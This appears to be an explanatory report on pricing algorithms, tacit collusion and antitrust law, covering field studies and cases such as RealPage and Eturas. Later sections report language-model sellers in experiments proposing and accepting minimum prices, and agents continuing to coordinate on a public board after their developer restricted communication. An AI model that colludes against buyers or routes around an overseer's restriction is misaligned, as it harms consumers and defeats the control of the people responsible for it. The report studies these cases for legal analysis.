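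Stations that buy software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Headquarters may help stations pay for new technology, and its decision should not depend on conditions at a single station. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) by about 15%. The estimate would overstate the software's effect if headquarters changed other pricing policies at the same time.

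Stations without local competitors did not gain, although they should have if better forecasts explained the higher margins. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. This comparison is the strongest part of the study. The software probably changed how the stations competed, because a single adopter should have profited if it simply helped a station choose a better price.

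A 40% increase in margins raises the price at the pump by much less than 40%. In a January 2021 draft of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 38% for pairs of stations, which came to 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. This delay fits programs that learn by trial and error. It would also fit managers taking a year to trust the software with higher prices, although vendors claim that most customers let it run without intervention. The data end in December 2018, so they would include only about half a year of higher margins for a pair that adopted in mid-2017.

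Once both stations had adopted the software, each was more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. According to the draft, the more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. This is the closest the petrol data come to the laboratory experiments with forced price cuts, and it suggests that undercutting was no longer profitable. However, a program doesn't have to learn this response, because a programmer can write a rule to match price cuts. Shell introduced a price-matching policy in 2015, two years before the software spread.

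The method used to identify adopters may also have misclassified some pairs. A station might change its prices more often just because the station across the road has started to. Some pairs counted as having two adopters may therefore have only one, which would make the comparison between one-adopter and two-adopter pairs less reliable.

### Fast and slow online retailers

Pricing software can also raise prices because it is faster than a rival's. In a 2019 draft, Brown and MacKay studied hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers and found signs that the retailers had different pricing technology. The published version, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), reports that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals.

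The standard test market from the Q-learning experiments shows why this matters. Suppose one seller changes its price once a week, while the other has a program that responds within minutes. The slow seller knows this when it sets its price. Under the market's demand formula, the outcome depends on how the program responds:

| Fast seller's response | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
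|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because both set prices at the same time | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Charges whatever earns it the most | 1.638 | 1.545 | 0.237 | 0.294 |
| Always matches the slow seller | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

In the second row, the slow seller gains little from a low price because the program would lower its price in response. The slow seller does better by charging more and selling to fewer customers, which allows the fast seller to charge more too. Both prices end up above the competitive level, and the fast seller makes most of the extra profit.

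Matching is even more profitable for both sellers. If the fast seller's program copies every price, the slow seller cannot win customers by cutting its price, so it chooses the monopoly price. This works only if the slow seller believes the fast one will keep matching instead of undercutting. Software makes that easier to believe, because the program responds automatically and the firm rarely rewrites its rule.

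Brown and MacKay's model uses the same logic, though its sellers choose their algorithms from a wider range of rules. Brown and MacKay find that simple algorithms can raise prices, keep sellers' prices different and make mergers more harmful to buyers. They call these outcomes competitive because the sellers do not reward or punish each other for past behavior. MacKay later co-wrote *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which treats such outcomes as a harm to consumers distinct from collusion.

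Automatic matching by both stations would fit the petrol results better than speed alone. In the example above, one fast seller is enough to raise both prices, but in the German pairs, adoption by only one station made no difference.

### Price wars and resets on Amazon

On Amazon, several merchants often sell the same product on the same page, and the cheapest offer usually gets most of the sales. Many merchants pay a repricing company to adjust their prices automatically. Leon Musolff measured the effects in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, published in *Management Science*. Firms that started using the tools cut their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%, so the software's first effect was a price war that benefited buyers.

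Repricing companies then tried to escape these price wars with the reset, a large price increase made at regular intervals in the hope that rivals will follow. For example, a program might undercut the cheapest rival by a few cents at a time until it reaches a floor of $20, then jump to $25 and start again. A rival that always charges slightly less than the cheapest competitor will follow it back up.

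Resetting strategies worked in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, where both rivals' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted one. A market that went through the average price fall and then the average increase would end up less than 1% above its starting price. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same products.

The cycles look like the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's simulations, but Musolff finds that another model fits the data better. In his model, sellers choose from the limited set of rules that repricing companies offer, and the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. If the available rules stayed the same, resets could spread and prices could rise significantly. But resets were fairly rare in his data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. People designed the resets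 to escape competition, so the higher prices are not autonomous algorithmic collusion.

Sellers on Amazon also bid for advertising. If their programs learn to keep these bids low, advertising costs less and the sellers can charge buyers less. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) develops this idea and finds support for it in Amazon data, where heavier use of algorithms went with lower prices for products that are hard to search for. This is a correlation, but it shows why researchers who look only at prices could misjudge the software's effects.

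### Rents set with shared software

American apartment buildings provide the best evidence on what happens when competitors use the same program. Until 2017, two products from rival companies dominated the market for software that recommends rents to building managers: RealPage's YieldStar and Rainmaker's Lease Rent Option (LRO). Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used press releases, archived industry surveys and social media profiles to identify which management companies used which program. They combined this with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

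About a quarter of the buildings in their data used pricing software by the end of 2019. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by White House economists, estimates that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings used a RealPage algorithm.

Software could raise rents by responding faster to demand or by coordinating competing landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out what each explanation predicts for buildings that use the software:

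| Situation | If the software only responds faster | If it coordinates landlords | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, compared with non-users | Lower rents, higher occupancy | Rents at least as high, lower occupancy | Lower rents, higher occupancy |
| Recovery, compared with non-users | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |
| More neighbors use the same program | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |

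The recession of 2008 to 2010 gives clear evidence of faster responses, which benefited some tenants. Both explanations predict the same result for the recovery of 2014 to 2016, so that period does not help distinguish them. The last row points to coordination, because faster responses alone cannot produce that pattern, although rising costs in the same neighborhoods could. A larger share of neighbors using the other program had no statistically significant effect, which also fits coordination through a shared program.

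To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They then calculated the markup over cost that a landlord would charge if it maximized only its own profit, and the markup if all users of the same program maximized their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of cost. Under the correct assumption, unexplained changes in cost should be unrelated to outside factors that affect markups but not costs. The joint-profit assumption did better on this test among users of each program. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

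RealPage bought LRO in December 2017. The test was inconclusive for the combined group of users after the purchase. Calder-Wang and Kim see this as consistent with RealPage's statement that it kept the two systems separate.

They estimate that coordination raised markups by $25 per apartment per month in 2019 and that landlords used the software to price 4.2 million apartments. Multiplying these figures gives about $1.26 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion they report.

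The effect on rents may be small because most apartments are already occupied. When one building raises its rent, tenants can move to another only if it has vacancies. If the other buildings are nearly full, landlords lose few tenants to each other and have little to gain from coordinating. An article for PYMNTS makes this argument, based on work by the economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. It also points out that a landlord may leave an apartment empty hoping for a higher rent later, so lower occupancy is not always a sign of coordination.

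The joint-profit test shows only which of two assumptions fits better. A third possibility is that pooled data gave landlords a more accurate picture of the market, which can change rents even if nobody colludes. A preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), proposes a way to distinguish rents that better information could explain from those that would require landlords to punish each other over time.

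Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and do not claim to know how coordination arose. The simplest explanation is hub-and-spoke coordination, in which a common supplier gives competing landlords advice that raises their joint profit. This would not require any program to learn to collude on its own. Plaintiffs suing RealPage allege a similar arrangement.

### AI pricing jobs and markups

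Adams, Fang and colleagues, in *The rise of AI pricing* (2026), study the whole American economy instead of a single market. They searched online job advertisements for positions that mention pricing and require AI skills, and treated firms that posted them as users of AI pricing. Such positions' share of all pricing jobs has risen more than tenfold since 2010.

The rise in job advertisements shows growing interest in AI pricing, but not how many prices AI sets. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* notes that a firm may advertise when it only plans to adopt the technology. The measure can also miss firms that buy pricing software instead of hiring people to build it, as petrol stations, Amazon merchants and landlords often do.

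Firms with more AI pricing jobs also raised their markups faster. The Kansas City Fed reports that an increase of one percentage point in a firm's share of AI pricing jobs predicts cumulative growth of 0.3% in markups, more than 1% in sales, and nearly 3% in employment. Larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI pricing, so the software may not have caused all of this growth.

Even if it did, collusion would not be the obvious explanation. In a working-paper version, Adams and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model of a monopolist that does not fully know its demand and uses AI to learn about it. This firm can raise its markup even though it has no competitor to collude with.

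### Did the software learn to collude?

*Who Leads and Who Collects* calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "substantial". This is fair if it means that some pricing software has raised prices in some markets. It does not extend to programs that discover collusion by themselves, mainly because outsiders rarely know which algorithm a firm runs. Firms do not usually disclose even whether they use AI to set prices, as Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*

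The petrol study comes closest to showing that pricing programs learned to keep prices high in a real market. Vendors advertise programs that learn from their own results, margins rose only after a long delay, and stations began to follow each other's price cuts. But the economists do not know which program each station ran. If both stations in a pair used the same vendor, its design might have kept prices high without the programs learning to do so from each other. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software, which could show how often rivals share a vendor.

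Much less is known about language models that set live prices. Fish and colleagues report that several big airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. Their adoption does not establish that a language model chooses the fares, or that fares have risen as a result. The field studies that *Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) cites concern conventional pricing software. To study a language model that sets prices in a real market, economists would need its instructions as well as its prices, because the wording of the instructions strongly affected GPT-4's prices in the laboratory.

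## Why does antitrust law struggle when nobody agreed?

Competition law mostly prohibits certain ways of reaching high prices and leaves the high prices themselves alone. Suppose a regulator could prove that the programs at two petrol stations had taught themselves to punish price cuts, and that drivers paid more as a result. In the United States, it would still have to show that the stations had agreed to something. In the European Union, it would have to show at least that they had knowingly cooperated. (EU regulators can also act against a dominant firm that charges excessive prices, but they rarely do, and American federal antitrust law has no equivalent.)

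### What American courts mean by an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts now treat all three as a single requirement, an agreement. An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal in itself, so nobody has to prove that prices rose.

American judges have described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" and as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Harrington points out that these descriptions come close to what economists mean by collusion, in which sellers follow a common scheme of rewards and punishments because each expects the others to follow it. But courts also ask how the sellers came to expect this, and they have rarely found a conspiracy without some evidence that the sellers communicated.

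The word "tacit" causes confusion because judges and economists use it differently. Judges accept that an agreement can be tacit, meaning that the parties showed their assent without putting it into words. Tacit collusion, as economists use the term, requires no assent. When sellers knowingly match each other's prices without an agreement, American courts call it conscious parallelism, which is lawful.

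The rule about parallel conduct owes much to a dispute over a cinema. The Crest, which opened in a Baltimore suburb in 1949, asked the big film distributors one by one for the right to show new films first. They all refused and kept first runs for eight downtown cinemas. The Crest sued them for conspiracy and lost before a jury. On appeal, its owner argued that the matching refusals proved the conspiracy, so the judge should not have left the question to the jury.

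The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954). Each distributor had given its own reasons for refusing, such as that the Crest could draw on less than a tenth of a downtown cinema's area. The Court held that parallel behavior can help persuade a jury that there was an agreement but is not an offense in itself. Wisehart (1954), in *Regulation of Business-Sherman Act-Conscious Parallelism of Action*, summarized the result by saying that whether to infer a conspiracy from conscious parallelism is a question of fact for the jury.

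Today many such cases never reach a jury. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused four regional telephone companies of agreeing to obstruct new competitors and stay out of each other's territory. The companies allegedly controlled at least 90% of the local telephone market. One chief executive had said that entering another company's territory might bring in quick money but would not be right. The Court still ruled for the companies, because each had its own reasons to behave this way. A complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct that could just as well be independent does not meet that standard.

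This rule makes pricing software hard to challenge. Plaintiffs normally get access to a firm's internal records only after their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. A customer who suspects two programs of keeping prices high can see the prices, but not the code, the training records or any messages. The complaint may describe only parallel prices, and a judge would dismiss it before anyone had examined the programs.

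Lawyers use the term "plus factors" for the additional evidence that can support an inference of agreement. Records of meetings or calls shortly before a price increase are the most persuasive. Another plus factor is conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, such as raising prices when demand is weak. In Twombly, both sides accepted that an agreement would be plausible if several competitors made complex and unprecedented pricing changes at the same time for no other discernible reason.

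Software weakens some of these inferences. A learning program regularly tries prices that lose money unless its rival also charges more, so a costly price increase may be an experiment. Two firms might also change their pricing at the same time because both installed the same update. Records of communication are still useful evidence, but programs that learn only from market data do not produce any.

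### Why judges tolerate tacit collusion

Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defended the rule in 1962. He argued that a seller with few rivals would be irrational to ignore how they will react to its price. A court can forbid meetings between competitors, but it can hardly order a seller to disregard those reactions when it sets a price. Turner concluded that interdependent pricing alone is not a conspiracy. Where it did serious harm, he preferred to restructure the market, for example by breaking up large firms.

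Richard Posner, another law professor, disagreed in 1969. He argued that having few sellers does not automatically lead to high prices, because each seller still has to choose not to undercut the others. A seller that raises its price hoping rivals will follow is in effect making them an offer, which they accept by following. If courts punished this as they punish a cartel, sellers would have a reason to stop.

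Judges have mostly followed Turner. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote as an appeals judge in 1988 that interdependent pricing is undesirable but that it is nearly impossible to devise a workable court order against it. Posner, who also became an appeals judge, repeated the comparison with an offer in a 2002 opinion. But in 2010 he wrote that a firm may lawfully raise its price and count on competitors to do the same, as long as it does not communicate with them about it.

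Software somewhat weakens Turner's objection, because a court that cannot tell managers what to think could still order a firm to remove part of its pricing program. Deciding what to remove would be hard, though, since competitive sellers also respond to rivals' prices. Software also creates a problem for Posner's proposal, because a firm cannot decide to stop colluding if it doesn't know that its program has started. The risk of a fine would still give the firm a reason to find out.

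In Harrington's account, sellers communicate, their communication leads to collusion, and collusion leads to supracompetitive prices. The harm comes from the collusion and the high prices, yet American law prohibits only the communication. He traces this to a problem of evidence, because the strategy of rewards and punishments that sustains collusion exists only in managers' heads. If one petrol station raises its price and another follows, the first may have invited the second to collude, or both may have faced the same rise in crude oil costs. Courts look for communication instead because it is easier to observe.

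The legal scholar Louis Kaplow has observed that, oddly, this arrangement imposes heavy penalties on sellers for communicating to help themselves collude, but lets them collude freely if they can do so without communicating. People usually find this difficult when there are more than two or three of them. If pricing programs find it easier, collusion will less often involve the communication that courts look for.

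### The limits of Section 5

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also use Section 5 of the FTC Act, a broader statute that bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements. In 1979 the FTC used it against the four American makers of lead additives for petrol, in a case now known as Ethyl, after one of the companies.

The FTC objected to practices that each of the four producers had adopted separately and that, in its view, made high prices easier to maintain. It did not claim that the producers had agreed on anything. Ethyl and Du Pont promised each customer that no other customer would pay less. This discourages discounts, because a seller that lowers its price for one customer has to lower it for all of them. The two firms also gave customers extra notice of price increases, and all four producers included delivery in their prices.

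In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order. The judges doubted that the practices had reduced competition, because one of the four producers had made more than 80% of its sales at a discount. They also ruled that in future cases without even a tacit agreement, the FTC must show at least some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. The court feared that without such a standard, firms could not tell what they were allowed to do. One of the judges agreed with the result but would have left the standard to a later case.

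Ordinary pricing software would pass this test easily, because firms have legitimate reasons to buy it. Harrington lists several, including better estimates of demand and faster reactions to market changes. The FTC would have a better chance against a single feature of a program, such as a rule that retaliates against price cuts and serves no other purpose. The appeals court said that the FTC's argument might have had some merit if the producers had offered no legitimate reason for what they did. But the standard fits a learned response badly, because nobody at the firm adopted the response for any reason, legitimate or not.

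### Concerted practices in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It also prohibits concerted practices, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an agreement. Firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do and are likely to do, but they may not make contact, directly or through others, to influence a competitor or reveal their own plans.

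European judges have had to decide how much parallel prices can prove. Between 1964 and 1967, the main producers of dyes raised their prices three times, by almost the same amounts and at almost the same time. The best known of the resulting *Dyestuffs* cases is the European Court of Justice's *Imperial Chemical Industries Limited v. Commission of the European Communities* (1972). In *Cassella Farbwerke v Commission* (1972), decided the same day, the court held that parallel behavior is not itself a concerted practice, but can be strong evidence of one if it produces conditions that differ from normal competition in that market. The producers had also announced some of the increases in advance, which removed much of the risk a firm takes when it raises its price alone.

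The same court demanded much stronger proof in its 1993 Wood Pulp judgment. The European Commission, which enforces Article 101, had accused about 40 wood pulp producers of coordinating their prices, partly because they announced similar prices every quarter. Economic experts appointed by the court found that the features of the market could explain the pattern. The judges held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation, and that the announcements were not in themselves an infringement.

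Eturas, decided in 2016, is the judgment closest to pricing software. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the text. The company Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. On 25 August 2009, its director emailed at least one agency to ask for a vote on lowering the online discount. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator sent a message to at least two agencies' internal mailboxes, saying that discounts above 3% would automatically fall to 3% from 14:00 that day and that this would help agencies preserve their commission. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

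Lithuania's competition authority found that 30 agencies and Eturas had taken part in a concerted practice. It had no evidence that the agencies had talked to each other. Several replied that they had never read the message or that Eturas had acted alone.

The court held that authorities may presume an agency took part in the concerted practice if it knew of the message, according to *CJEU*, a case summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. An agency could escape the presumption by, for example, publicly distancing itself from the practice or reporting it to the authorities. Lexgo's *Court of Justice clarified the concept of a concerted practice* adds that a clear objection to the system's administrator could be enough, since an agency could not know who else had received the message.

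The outcome therefore depended on whether an agency knew of the message. Informa Connect, a business information company, explains that the presumption of innocence prevents an authority from inferring this knowledge just because someone sent the message. If other evidence also suggests that the agency read it, the authority may presume that it did, but must give the agency a chance to show otherwise.

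### Software that carries out a cartel

The easiest case is when people agree on prices and use software to keep to them. If two managers settle on a price by email and program their software to match it, the emails prove the agreement under Section 1 and Article 101, and the software is only the means of carrying it out.

American prosecutors brought such a case against sellers of posters on Amazon. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence And Joint Conduct* notes that the prosecution still appeared to rely on direct evidence of an agreement, although some commentators had expected the case to open a new area of law. The managers would be liable even if their programs had failed to raise prices, because agreeing to fix prices was itself the offense. Software may even help prosecutors, because code that implements a price-fixing plan is a more precise record than a witness's memory of a meeting.

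### A pricing provider that competitors share

Competing landlords or hotels may all get their prices from the same provider. Each one's contract with the provider is an agreement, but it is between a seller and its supplier, so a court would normally ask whether it harmed competition on balance. For a court to treat the arrangement as price fixing, a plaintiff has to show a connection among the competitors themselves. American lawyers call this connection the rim of the wheel in hub-and-spoke cases.

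Competitors can reach an agreement through a common business partner without speaking to each other. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Most of the requested restrictions soon appeared in the distributors' contracts. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because each distributor had gone along with the plan knowing that it depended on the others.

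A pricing provider that tells its customers their competitors will follow the same recommendations, and asks them to do the same, does nearly what the writer of that letter did. Under Eturas, customers who knew of such a message and stayed silent could face a presumption of participation, so a claim against them would depend on what they knew.

The claim is much weaker if several firms buy the same program without knowing about each other. In a 2017 statement that Harrington quotes, the Justice Department wrote that such firms may end up with aligned prices even though "they have reached no agreement". Economic evidence alone does not fill this gap. For example, Calder-Wang and Kim's evidence of coordination among American landlords does not show what the landlords knew about each other's plans.

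Providers that pool their customers' confidential data fall between these two situations. A landlord that gives a provider its rents and vacancies, knowing that the provider will use them to advise competitors, is in a kind of indirect contact with those competitors. European law prohibits such contact if it reveals a firm's plans, and American courts can treat the information exchange itself as a restraint of trade. Courts in several countries have begun to decide when the use of pricing software is unlawful.

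### Independent algorithms that learn to retaliate

In the third case, two firms separately install learning programs that use only market data. Harrington imagines two booksellers. Neither manager understands the programs or knows that the other has one. Profits seem slightly lower at first, but then prices and profits rise, so each manager keeps the program. Suppose that the programs have learned to punish price cuts. About half of Calvano and colleagues' pairs did so in the strict sense that neither seller could gain by changing its strategy.

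The Section 1 claim fails because there was no agreement. The firms did not communicate, and each manager decided alone to buy the software and to keep it. Proof that the programs retaliate would not help the plaintiff, because it would only establish collusion in Harrington's narrow sense, which American law permits when sellers reach it without communicating.

Under Article 101, the claim fails because nobody knowingly cooperated. A regulator could cite Dyestuffs to argue that the prices do not reflect normal competition, but under the Wood Pulp standard, coordination between the firms would have to be the only plausible explanation. Experiments offer another explanation, which is that learning programs can reach high prices on their own. This research could help defendants, because as the evidence for it gets stronger, high prices prove less about what managers did. Even a real cartel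 could use the research to argue that its software was responsible.

The experiments would help only a firm that used similar software in a similar market. Many of the Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. If prices rose a week after two firms installed such programs, self-taught collusion would be an unlikely explanation, and a court might reasonably suspect another cause.

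### Language models that message each other

The fourth case is the reverse of the third. Several experiments let language-model sellers message each other, and some of the models proposed minimum prices and accepted each other's proposals. If two human managers had exchanged those messages, an agreement would be easy to prove, because an explicit proposal and acceptance are the clearest evidence of one that a court can get.

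Price fixing is illegal whatever its effect, so messages between sellers can matter legally even when they do no harm. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, sellers with messages earned less than those without, but human sellers who agreed on minimum prices would still have broken Section 1. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers did not communicate and would have broken no rule, although their profits came close to the monopoly level. These results illustrate Harrington's diagnosis that the law targets communication, even though the higher profits in both experiments came without it.

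The doubtful element is whether the firms agreed. Suppose each firm told its model only to maximize profit, and nobody at either firm read the messages. Harrington considers whether the programs could have a meeting of minds. He cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them, just as a person could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing the language. Even if a program could understand something, mutual understanding would also require it to attribute thoughts to the other program and know that the other did the same. Harrington doubts that courts would accept that programs can have a meeting of minds.

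He wrote before language models could negotiate in plain English. Their messages make a mutual understanding look more plausible but don't settle the philosophical question. A court may not need to settle it, because judges usually infer agreement from what people say and do. A statute that nearly all American states have adopted already lets two firms' programs form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A firm that relies on this rule when its software buys paper could hardly object in principle to being treated the same way when that software fixes a price. But the statute governs contracts, and no similar rule exists for conspiracies.

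Whether the firm knew of the messages would also matter in Europe. In Eturas, the agencies could argue that no person had opened their mailbox. If a language model opens the mailbox, reads a proposal and adjusts its price, a court would have to decide whether the firm knows of the proposal. If the court decides that it does, staying silent becomes risky for the firm, because a model that privately rejects the proposal has not publicly distanced the firm from it. The firm might therefore need software that objects openly or alerts a person.

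The legal outcome may also depend on where the models post their messages. Anthropic's agents kept coordinating on a public board after the company restricted communication. In *Wood Pulp*, the judges did not treat public price announcements as an infringement in themselves, but in *Dyestuffs*, advance announcements counted against the producers. A posted price that customers can use is easier to defend than a message that only makes sense to competitors.

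An unanswered proposal could also create legal liability. In cartel cases, the FTC has used Section 5 mainly against firms that invited a competitor to collude when the competitor did not accept. A model that proposes a minimum price to a rival's model has sent such an invitation, if the law treats the message as the firm's own.

### Three separate difficulties

People often describe the legal problem as if it were one problem, but the four cases involve different combinations of three.

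| Case | Did the sellers communicate? | Did a person intend to coordinate? | Is the conduct clearly the firm's? | Where the claim succeeds or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a cartel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeds, because the managers agreed |
| Shared pricing provider | Sometimes, through the provider | Sometimes | Usually | Depends on what each firm knew about the others |
| Independent learning programs | No, they only saw market data | No | Unsettled | Fails, because there was no agreement or contact |
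| Language models that exchange messages | Yes | No | Unsettled | Depends on whether the models' messages count as the firms' |

Intention and communication can each be present without the other. A manager might install a program that matches every price cut, expecting competitors to notice and stop cutting. This manager intends prices to rise but has communicated only through prices, so the conduct is probably lawful conscious parallelism. When language models message each other, there is communication but no such intention.

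American prosecutors must prove intent to obtain a criminal conviction, so the fourth case, where intent is absent, would probably fail as a criminal case even if a civil claim succeeded. The European Commission can fine a firm for a negligent infringement as well as an intentional one, but it would first have to establish a concerted practice, which by definition requires firms to cooperate knowingly.

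The rules for attributing conduct to a company come from cases about people. An American company can be criminally liable for an antitrust violation by its employees even if they acted against its instructions. *Artificial intelligence*, a paper by the law firm CMS, compares liability for software with liability for employees, subsidiaries and joint ventures. A program fits none of these categories well. It is not a person who can conspire, as an employee is, but it also differs from an ordinary tool, which normally has no conduct apart from its user's.

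The 2016 EU judgment *VM Remonts* may offer a better comparison. A Latvian food supplier had hired an outside contractor to help with a bid for a public contract, and the contractor used that bid to prepare competing bids for two other firms. The court held that the supplier was liable if the contractor in fact worked under its direction or control, if the supplier knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk.

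On this reasoning, a firm could be responsible for an agent that it instructs and can switch off. Over time, it would also become easier to prove that the firm could have foreseen the collusion. Harrington assumes that managers could not have expected their programs to collude, which was reasonable in 2018. By 2026, Andon Labs and Anthropic had published reports of language models forming cartels in simulations, and a firm that gave such a model a way to communicate with competitors would have trouble arguing that it could not have expected collusion.

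Solving the attribution problem would not solve the others. A statute that treated every act of a pricing program as an act of the firm would probably settle the fourth case. It would not change the third, because the programs there only tracked prices and responded to them, which people may lawfully do.

### Is there a gap in the law?

The law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, who were among the first to write about the subject, argue that antitrust law has a gap. In 2015 they described four scenarios. In the first, software helps people carry out a cartel, and in the second, a common provider coordinates its customers. They report general agreement that existing law can deal with both. In the third, firms separately choose programs that react to rivals in predictable ways, and in the fourth, programs learn by themselves to keep prices high. Ezrachi and Stucke see the gap in the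 last two, where buyers may pay as much as they would under a cartel but a regulator cannot find an agreement.

Thibault Schrepel, also a law professor, disagrees in *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law* (2020). He considers algorithmic collusion marginal in practice and argues that it leaves the basic concepts of antitrust intact. An agreement carried out by software is still illegal, and coordination without an agreement is tacit collusion, which the law has always tolerated.

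The two sides disagree mainly about how common the problem is. Both accept that independent programs can reach high prices lawfully. Schrepel's view is easier to defend for the markets studied so far, because no field study has shown programs learning to collude on their own. But the law tolerates tacit collusion partly because of a belief that people seldom manage it with more than a few sellers. If software makes it common, the rule will cost buyers more than it did when judges adopted it. Schrepel also wrote before language models were setting prices, and his two categories do not settle the fourth case because it is unclear whether an agreement exists there.

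Others think existing law covers some of these agents. Gosselin and colleagues, in a 2017 article that Harrington quotes, argue that a firm cannot defend itself by saying its software learned to collude without its knowledge, because programmers made the software and could have made it comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that the Act only forbids communicating to reach an agreement, so a program that coordinates through prices alone already complies. Gosselin and colleagues' argument is much stronger against language models that message each other, because a developer or user could have prohibited the messages.

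The legal scholar Michal Gal took a middle position in 2019, arguing that a court could look at how firms chose and set up their programs. If a firm knowingly picks software that makes coordination easier and has no good competitive reason to do so, that choice might serve as a plus factor. This approach could reach a manager who installs a program to discourage price cuts, but not Harrington's booksellers, who did not know what their programs would learn.

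Courts have also worried that the law reaches too far. In EU Law Radar's text of Eturas, the Lithuanian court that referred the case doubted whether it could punish agencies on a presumption that they had read a message. Some of the agencies had made no sales through the system in the relevant period. The American judges in Ethyl and Twombly similarly feared that vague rules would punish firms for reacting normally to their market.

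Pricing software makes the fear of punishing ordinary competition more reasonable, because competitive programs also watch rivals and respond within minutes. If courts treated fast matching as evidence of an agreement, a shop that promised customers the lowest price in town could become a suspect. The concern is weaker when two agents settle on a minimum price in a written exchange, since firms don't need such an exchange to compete.

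## What have enforcers, courts and legislatures done?

Authorities have acted against sellers who agreed on prices and used software to keep to them, and against companies that took pricing advice from the same provider. No authority appears to have brought a case over separate programs that learned on their own to keep prices high. The main disputes since 2022 have involved landlords and hotels, and the most important issue has been whether a provider used one customer's private data to advise another.

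### Posters on Amazon

The earliest cases involved ordinary cartels. In 2015 David Topkins, who worked for an online poster seller, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon. He and his competitors had agreed on prices in 2013 and 2014 and used pricing software to keep to them. Topkins had written the code for his company's program. He agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

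Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided a similar case in August 2016. Two sellers of posters and frames, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's British site. GB eye set its software to match Trod's price when no other seller was cheaper, and Trod set its software to ignore GB eye's prices when undercutting competitors. The CMA fined Trod £163,371. GB eye paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

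In both cases, the agreement between people was decisive, so the authorities never had to consider what the software might have learned on its own.

### The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage

The Justice Department (DOJ) sued RealPage, the largest American provider of software that recommends rents, in August 2024. The DOJ added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. This case was harder because each landlord had a contract with RealPage, not with the other landlords.

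The *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two agreements that DOJ considered illegal. In the first, landlords shared private data on applications, signed leases, renewals and occupancy, knowing that RealPage used such data to advise their competitors. In the second, they agreed to use software that RealPage had designed to align their pricing. DOJ also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for this software.

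Some of the alleged alignment came from guardrails, which override the software's usual recommendation. RealPage's programmers wrote these rules, so the software didn't have to learn them. One guardrail limits how much a recommended rent can change in a day. If the limit is looser for increases than for decreases, rents rise faster than they fall.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. DOJ's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the main terms:

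- When the software recommends a rent, it may use only public information and the building owner's own private data. There are narrow exceptions. For example, a building with less than two years of records may borrow data from a building in another metropolitan area.
- RealPage may train its models on other owners' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from leases still in force.
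- Private data on rents may train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.
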